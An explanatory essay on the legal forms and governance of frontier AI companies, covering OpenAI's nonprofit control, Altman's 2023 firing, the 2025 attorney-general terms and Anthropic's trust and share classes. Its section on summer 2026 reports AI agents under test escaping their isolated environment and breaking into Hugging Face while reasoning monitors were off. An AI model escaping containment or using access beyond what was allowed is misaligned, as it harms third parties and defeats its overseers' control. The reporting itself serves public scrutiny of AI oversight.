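# Corporate law and the governance structures of frontier AI companies

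## The legal forms, and how OpenAI first combined them

Corporate governance is the law and private agreements that determine who runs a company, for whose benefit, and who can remove or sue the people in charge. It began to draw attention in AI because two of the leading developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day) rejected the usual American arrangement. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a company that the nonprofit controlled. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation in which a trust elects most of the directors. The founders of both doubted that the profit motive would keep the risks of AI in check.

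A frontier AI company's legal form matters most when its directors want to hold back a model that would make a lot of money because they think it is dangerous. Who makes that decision, and who can overrule it or challenge it in court, depends on the legal form.

### The ordinary corporation

In an ordinary US corporation, the stockholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. Directors have fiduciary duties, meaning they must by law act loyally and carefully for the company and its stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that stockholders enforce those duties with votes and lawsuits. Many of these lawsuits are derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms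 that invest in startups tend to take board seats along with their shares, which gives them a say in hiring and firing managers.

Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. This gives boards some room to act on conscience, because a board that shelves a product for fear of hurting someone can usually argue that doing so also serves the company's long-run interest by avoiding lawsuits, regulation, or damage to its reputation. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, write that managers of ordinary firms can get away with sacrificing profit for the public if the sacrifice is "modest, subtle, or occasional". A board would find it harder to defend giving up a lucrative product line for years while openly saying that it did so on principle.

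The rule also protects directors only in court, so stockholders who dislike a decision can still elect a different board. *Amoral Drift* takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that public companies abandon their social commitments over time, partly because boards fear a takeover and partly because directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize share value.

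### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It may earn money, but its assets must serve its stated purpose, and its directors owe their fiduciary duties to that purpose. With no stockholders to elect them, the directors typically choose their own successors. Typically, only the directors and the state attorney general have standing (the right to bring a particular claim to court) to sue directors for neglecting the purpose. A nonprofit also cannot sell shares in itself, which became a problem for OpenAI.

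A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose stockholders elect the board and hope for a return. Delaware's version differs from an ordinary corporation only by a few short sections of the Delaware Code, collected under *Public Benefit Corporations*. The company's certificate of incorporation, or charter, must name at least one specific public benefit. Directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute doesn't rank or weight these interests, and according to Fried and Reiter, no court has done so either. A board could therefore claim to have balanced them whether it released a risky model or withheld it.

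Section 365 makes either claim hard to attack. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning company stock is not by itself a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally. This matters because Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. A stockholder who proves that the board failed to balance may therefore win a court order but no damages.

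At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement of its objectives for the public benefit, the standards its board chose to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well it met those objectives. A charter can require the company to publish the statement or use an outside certifier, but the statute requires neither.

A company can leave the form easily because the current text sets no special vote for doing so. Under the general rule for charter amendments in section 242, the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting stock approves it. A company that wants a stricter requirement has to write one into its own charter. The investment firm Variant's *AI Governance* also says that leaving takes a simple majority, and H2O, an open legal casebook, describes the same process for companies adopting the form. In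 2020, Delaware made it easier for public companies to adopt the form, according to the Grunin Center for Law and Social Entrepreneurship's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025).

PBCs also have a stricter rule on who can sue. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, a derivative suit requires no minimum holding. To enforce a PBC's balancing duty, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million where that is less. In a private company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock, which only a handful of investors could put together, whereas $2 million of stock would be enough if the same company were listed.

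The beneficiaries cannot sue to make the board weigh their interests properly. Under section 365, directors owe no duty to a person because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a product may still have an ordinary injury claim. Only stockholders can sue over how the board weighs public safety, and they have a financial stake in one of the interests being weighed.

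Scholars disagree about how much the PBC form adds. *Amoral Drift* reports a view that it is nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already protects most directors who consider interests other than the stockholders'. Fried and Reiter see a real difference, because a PBC's managers can sacrifice profit in ways that are large, visible and continuing. Both points seem right. The form protects directors who already want to limit the pursuit of profit, but the public cannot use it to make them do so.

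Elon Musk's company xAI shows how easily a frontier AI company can drop benefit corporation status, although it did so under Nevada's rules rather than Delaware's. It incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's counterpart of the PBC. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Nevada law required a yearly public report and an outside assessment. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its nonprofit mission. The press did not report the change until 2025, after CNBC found it in state records (MediaPost, *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*). Gadinis (2026), in teaching slides on corporate AI law, also lists xAI as a standard corporation after about a year as a benefit corporation. The company has since merged with Musk's rocket maker SpaceX and taken the name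 SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*).

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its capped-profit company

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Altman said in 2017 that they chose this form because OpenAI never wanted to be making decisions to benefit shareholders. Critics of the company later quoted his statement in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

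Donations did not raise enough money. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission, and that it had built a hybrid. Most employees moved to a new for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which later became a limited liability company. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

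Delaware lets the parties to a partnership or limited liability company rewrite fiduciary duties by contract. OpenAI chose a partnership and used that freedom to put its mission first. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the OpenAI Charter (a statement of principles, separate from the certificate of incorporation) came before their financial stake, even if they lost all of it. OpenAI advised investors in the paperwork to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The 2019 company was stricter in this respect than a PBC. Not For Private Gain later pointed out that a PBC's directors have no duty to place the mission above everything else unless the certificate of incorporation adds one.

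Under the financial arrangement, called capped profit, investors and employees could receive returns up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and the nonprofit owned everything beyond that. The multiple was 100 for the first round. TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $500 million, but if it earned $900 million, the nonprofit would receive nothing from the cap. Below the cap, these investors therefore had the same reason to want profit as any other investors.

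OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds, and for a while they did fall. *Info on OpenAI’s "profit cap"*, a post on an online forum, notes that OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor, and that Altman put the figure at "single digits" in 2021. But in 2023 The Economist reported a rule change under which the 100-fold cap would rise. A rising cap delays any payout to the nonprofit. The company's governing agreement was private, so outsiders could not check how much of the original promise remained.

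### The firing of Sam Altman, November 2023

By 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and, according to Fried and Reiter, held 49% of the for-profit company. It had no seat on the nonprofit's board, whose six members were Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, the board's chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley.

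At noon on 17 November, on a video call without Brockman, the other four directors told Altman that they were dismissing him as chief executive and director. They stated publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal minutes before the announcement. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit the same day.

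Over the weekend Microsoft said publicly that it was committed to OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return, and the investment firm Thrive Capital also campaigned to bring him back. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That was a fair reading of the directors' duty under the 2019 documents, which put the mission ahead of every investor's stake, though people have quoted the reply as a sign of how out of touch the board was.

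On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. On 20 November the staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, while Fried and Reiter count 700 from 770. By either count, more than nine in ten had signed, including Murati and even Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

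The board gave in late on 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of D'Angelo, former Twitter chair Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

No one ever legally overruled the directors. Altman testified in 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successor. A jury rejected the lawsuit that May. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* also quotes an older remark of his that came up at the trial, that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn’t quite work".

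It failed because the company's value lay in people who could leave and in a partner able to employ them all. *Amoral Drift* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with a large share in future profits, and argues that OpenAI shielded its board from stockholders but exposed it to superstakeholders. The staff's letter gave other reasons, accusing the directors of incompetence and of undermining the mission, and money may not have been the main motive for everyone who signed. In June 2026, Murati still believed that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on Bloomberg.

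Why the board dismissed Altman remains in dispute. The law firm WilmerHale investigated, though it was hired by the board that had replaced the one under review. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but in haste and without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

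Safety was apparently at least part of the motive, according to Fried and Reiter. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", since Altman stayed and leading safety-minded researchers left. Sworn testimony in the Musk case gives some support to the view that safety was a motive. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley spoke of "real doubts" about whether the board could trust what Altman told it, and of worry that the nonprofit was losing control just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review.

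The two accounts are more compatible than they are made out to be. A part-time board learns about a model's dangers mostly from the chief executive, so it cannot oversee safety if it cannot believe him. Even so, nobody has shown that the directors were trying to stop a particular model, and the events of November 2023 tested only their power to replace the chief executive.

### A dangerous but profitable model under each form

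The directors of an ordinary corporation may hold back a finished model after a warning from safety staff, even if the model is forecast to earn large profits. Any stockholder can sue, but will very probably lose if the directors studied the risk, had no conflict of interest and can connect the delay to the company's own interests. The greater threat to the directors is the next board election, when stockholders can replace them.

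In a PBC the stockholders can replace the board just as easily. But the directors can cite public safety as their reason without claiming that it serves long-run profit, and a stockholder who objects must first meet the ownership threshold. If the board instead ignores the warning and releases the model, the same deference protects that decision. The stockholders who could challenge it stand to profit from it, and the PBC statute gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the balance.

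Under OpenAI's 2019 structure, the decision belonged to nonprofit directors whom investors could not vote out and whose only duty was to the mission. Investors had agreed in advance that the mission would come before their returns. On paper this is the strongest answer of the three, but November 2023 showed how much it depended on the staff's consent. WilmerHale criticized the board's haste, which suggests that a board that had prepared its case and explained a specific danger might have kept more of the staff on its side. Fried and Reiter conclude instead that directors who answer to nobody with money at risk might work well for years, even indefinitely, but that investors run a serious risk in giving them full power. If such directors did too little and released a dangerous model, investors had no reason to complain and the public had no standing to sue. That left enforcement to the state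 attorneys general, who used their authority over the nonprofit when OpenAI set out to change its structure again.

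## The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

### Why a state official enforces a charity's purpose

The people a charity exists to help are often too numerous or too loosely defined to go to court when it strays from its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit is an extreme case, since its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI (2025) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because letting everyone who might benefit sue could lead to endless lawsuits, American states rely on their attorneys general to hold charities to their purposes. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means humanity. Donors usually cannot sue either,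 because the money is no longer theirs.

Delaware and California both had authority over OpenAI. The founders incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware, so Delaware law defines its directors' duties. California had authority because the organization operates there. In its counterclaims against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) said that its principal place of business was San Francisco and that it was registered in California as an out-of-state nonprofit. California's charity supervision statute covers such corporations if they do business or hold assets in the state.

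### The plan to end nonprofit control

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI meant to restructure. OpenAI published its plan that December. The for-profit company would become a PBC and take over control of the business from the nonprofit. The nonprofit would receive shares in return and spend its wealth on charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

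OpenAI restructured mostly for commercial reasons. It needed far more capital than it had foreseen, and investors putting in that much wanted conventional shares. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, adds that the nonprofit form made it hard to pay employees in stock.

Opposition to the restructuring intensified in April 2025. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, sent the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a petition titled *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, former OpenAI staff and others, published its open letter the same month.

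Both started from the rule that a charity's assets must stay with its purpose. OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to the mission, and the petition argued that Bonta could enforce that pledge as a charitable trust. In its 15 May reply to Bonta, OpenAI denied having breached a "purported charitable trust" and said it had changed its structure over the years to pursue the same mission against rivals focused on private gain.

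Not For Private Gain's letter also treated control of the company as the nonprofit's most important charitable asset. A typical charity's building is worth about as much to its mission as the money from selling it. But OpenAI's nonprofit existed to influence how AGI gets built, and control gave it the legal power to direct one of the few companies likely to build it. OpenAI's plan treated that power as something the nonprofit could trade for a large shareholding.

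If the asset is control of OpenAI, no payment can replace it, because the nonprofit could not use the money to buy control of another leading AI company. OpenAI answered that the exchange would create one of the best-funded nonprofits in history, which is a good reply to the charge of underpayment but doesn't address the argument about control. The critics disagreed about this, though. EyesOnOpenAI wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit, and cited Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Money can substitute for a health insurer because it can buy health care elsewhere, but it works much less well as a substitute when a charity's purpose is to steer a technology.

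No court ruled on this. In early May 2025, ten days before its reply to the petition, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

### The terms of October 2025

On 28 October 2025, both attorneys general announced that they would not object to the revised plan. Bonta had investigated for a year and a half, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), and Jennings had hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on the finances. California's conditions are in the office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), referred to here as the California memorandum. Delaware secured nearly the same commitments.

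The recapitalization turned the for-profit company into OpenAI Group PBC and left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of it, a stake worth $130 billion at the time. Microsoft received about 27%, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), and employees and other investors hold the rest. The deal also removed the caps on investors' profits. The Foundation gave up its claim to everything above those caps in exchange for an ordinary share of the company. It gets money sooner this way, but would get much less if OpenAI became enormously profitable. The Foundation had $167 billion in December 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times.

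The Foundation's 26% stake would not be enough to win an ordinary board election. Its control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. The memorandum describes only the appointment power as "sole", so other stockholders may also be able to remove a director, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, or create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock.

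The terms replace a PBC's usual balancing duty on safety and security issues. OpenAI's charter must require the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on these issues, and not stockholders' financial interests. But this does not quite require them to put safety first. A director who sincerely believes that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals could vote to release a risky model while considering only the mission.

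The agreement gives its strongest power to the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can demand safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety decisions. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

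The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The Foundation also pays for any experts the office hires to review such a step. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year. These terms give the attorney general information and time but no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop a transaction. Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

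### A dangerous but profitable model under the new terms

If OpenAI's safety staff warned in advance that a lucrative model was dangerous, the PBC's board could withhold it, as any PBC's board could. If the board wanted to release the model anyway, the Safety and Security Committee could stop it. Investors could not elect a board friendlier to their interests. A stockholder who sued over the lost profit would have a weak case, since the charter forbids directors to take that loss into account.

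Only the Foundation's own board can overrule the committee, whose authority it set out in a written resolution in September 2024. The board could narrow that authority, but it would have to tell Bonta about any material change first.

If the board and the committee instead both allowed the model's release, the attorneys general could sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting the charity's purpose, and California could also sue under the memorandum. The Foundation could sue too, since its 26% stake is well above the 2% a stockholder needs to enforce the PBC directors' duties. In principle this fills a gap in the PBC form, because stockholders able to sue usually have no duty to the public and the Foundation does. But the Foundation's directors would have to decide to bring the suit, and they would also be most of the defendants.

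### Whether the Foundation controls the company in practice

When the deal was signed, every member of the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the PBC. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of EyesOnOpenAI, told LAist that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control illusory because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company.

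The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to add a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank CEOs, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, but both joined the company's board as well as the Foundation's (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain (2026) points out in a review of OpenAI's compliance that their banks are also significant OpenAI customers.

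Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second Foundation-only director on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, and also joined the Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and he listed slowing development among the things companies could do. The critics' *OpenAI Report Card* calls his appointment the bare minimum because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the PBC's board as well. That criticism is right about the full board but understates the change to the committee, which now has two members with no seat at the PBC.

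Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence so far that the Foundation's control is real. But Not For Private Gain's account of the testimony omits when and why the committee acted, and a short delay is easy to accept. The Foundation's control would face a much harder test if the committee tried to keep a flagship product off the market for a year.

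The events of summer 2026 are less encouraging. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 700 agents took part. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, whose account draws largely on OpenAI's disclosures, company responders linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests, and OpenAI realized its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

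Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard any of this beforehand. Its mandate covers development as well as release, so it could have asked for better isolation or monitoring. But the power that the attorneys general stressed most, to halt a release, did not help here because the harm came from unreleased models. A committee of part-time directors can block a launch by refusing to approve it, but to catch a bad decision during a test, it needs people inside the company who will tell it what is happening.

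Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to this work, and it had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the phrase is limited evidence of how he sees the nonprofit's role, but it is consistent with where the hiring has gone.

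### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to do through a private lawsuit what the attorneys general had chosen to do by negotiation. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) contained more than twenty claims, including breach of charitable trust, false advertising, antitrust violations and racketeering. The charitable trust claim came closest to the attorneys general's work. Donating to OpenAI was not enough to give him standing to bring that claim, so he had to argue that he had given the money on terms that bound OpenAI to a particular purpose.

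Musk had also made Bonta a party to his lawsuit against OpenAI. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reported that Bonta asked to be dismissed, arguing in part that the Eleventh Amendment limits suits against states in federal court. After the October deal, Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI’s unlawful conduct" with a hasty agreement.

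Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments*, 2026). In May the jury rejected the suit, in which Musk had sought $150 billion (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

The verdict resolved Musk's claims, but it did not decide whether the October 2025 terms protect the charity well enough or whether OpenAI has kept to them. Those questions are for the two states to decide. Under the memorandum, Bonta waived none of his rights, and the agreement has no bearing on any other litigation.

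### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the break-in as the foreseeable result of testing models that OpenAI knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

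Bonta brought the suit under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, rather than under the memorandum. He could have brought either claim against a company with no charitable mission. These claims are probably easier to win than one based on the memorandum, which would require him to prove what directors were thinking, because he would have to show that they had considered something other than the mission. Under the laws he chose, he can rely on what the company did and what it told the public.

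Even so, the complaint suggests that the memorandum has worked poorly as a means of oversight. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations. A year later the office complained that its subpoenas had produced blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. The complaint also quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement on joining the Foundation's board, so the state is using a director's own warning against the charity he helps govern.

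Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the penalties would come to about $200,000 per defendant, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The orders matter far more because a judge could set conditions on how the company tests its models. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

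Days earlier, Public Citizen and three other organizations had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies in the same court under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists Tyler Whitmer, who also co-wrote Not For Private Gain's review, as one of the groups' lawyers. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs, but not Bonta, to have lost money or property themselves. If the groups meet that requirement, the public will have a way to sue that doesn't depend on charity law or owning stock.

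### A stock market listing and the calls to reopen the deal

OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The Class N stock can remain in place after a listing, and the Foundation would have to approve any new class of shares that votes on directors. Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the PBC's charter as of September 2026, but wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's appointment power and the safety committee's contract will continue after a listing.

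The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wants Bonta to act before then. In a letter described by the Economic Security Project, it asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to examine whether the Foundation's governance protects them from conflicts of interest. In a letter reported by ArcaMax, the coalition accused OpenAI of self-dealing because Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that does business with OpenAI.

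Bonta cannot rewrite the memorandum alone, since ending it requires both parties' written consent. But he agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing material. If the coalition or his investigators could show otherwise, he would have grounds to reopen the deal.

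## Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic's founders chose the PBC form but thought it insufficient. It permits directors to weigh the public's interests, as Anthropic explained in 2023, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue those directors. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a stockholder whose trustees elect some of the board and have no financial stake in Anthropic.

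### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

In most trusts, the trustees manage property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The trustees of a purpose trust instead work toward a stated goal, and Delaware law lets the trust agreement name who may enforce the trust. Anthropic's Trust shares the company's goal of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

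Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who advised Anthropic on the Trust, described its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post for a Harvard Law School forum. According to the lawyers, the company, which the trustees help to oversee, can enforce the trust agreement in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The lawyers mention no role for the public or for an attorney general, even though the trustees serve humanity.

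The Trust gets its power from Class T stock, which Anthropic created in 2023 when it closed its third major funding round. At first this stock let the trustees elect one of five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, with a majority guaranteed within four years. Anthropic wanted time to correct an experimental design before the Trust became powerful. Investors in that round and later ones also received a board seat.

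Trustees must also receive advance notice of certain major actions. According to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, these include handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees cannot veto these actions and would have to rely on the directors they elected. They can ask the company for information and resources, but it may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

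Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. The original group included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.

As a safeguard for investors, a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust gained seats. The trustees could also agree changes with the stockholders, or with the board until the Trust gained the power to elect most of it. After that point, the trustees would have been negotiating with a board whose majority they could choose.

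Anthropic did not publish the percentages. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had therefore never shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Its main concern was that anyone who read the trust agreement might see at once that the Trust had no real power. It also noted in passing that even people drafting such an agreement in good faith could easily leave the trustees powerless in practice, because the job is to resist people with enormous sums at stake. Anthropic could have answered this by publishing the agreement, but loops wrote that it was still private in early October 2026. So was a voting agreement mentioned in the charter, which might limit the Trust's choice of directors.

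### A majority for five weeks

On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the company's board, and that Trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, puts the original deadline for that majority at September 2027, about 17 months later.

The Trust lost that majority on 22 May, when Jay Kreps, a software executive it had appointed, stepped down. Of the six remaining directors, the Trust had appointed three: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Stockholders had elected the other three: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and Yasmin Razavi. This count involves some guesswork, because Anthropic never announced who had appointed Liddell, and loops worked it out by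 elimination.

Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. Kreps's seat was still empty in early October, so for more than four months the Trust's directors could not outvote the stockholders' directors if Amodei sided with the stockholders' directors. The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat, so the episode is a reason to criticize their slowness but is little evidence about their legal powers.

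### The founders' votes after the listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, and they were due to start trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). By the time the offering closed on 20 November, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

The company set out five classes of stock in the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

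| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general stockholder vote | None |
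| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Trust chooses four of the board's seven directors and can remove them. Stockholders elect the other three in a general vote, and Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders, holds 50.1% of that vote. Public stockholders therefore cannot elect any director on their own. Investors no longer have a reserved seat.

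The members of Founder LLC are the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) pointed out that any four of them can decide how it votes. If most of them cannot agree, Founder LLC must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). While Class F exists, public stockholders could therefore decide a seat only if the founders deadlock.

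Issuing more shares does not dilute the 50.1%. The founders also keep their Class F votes when they give away their own shares, which matters because each has pledged to donate 80% of their stake. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in Founder LLC.

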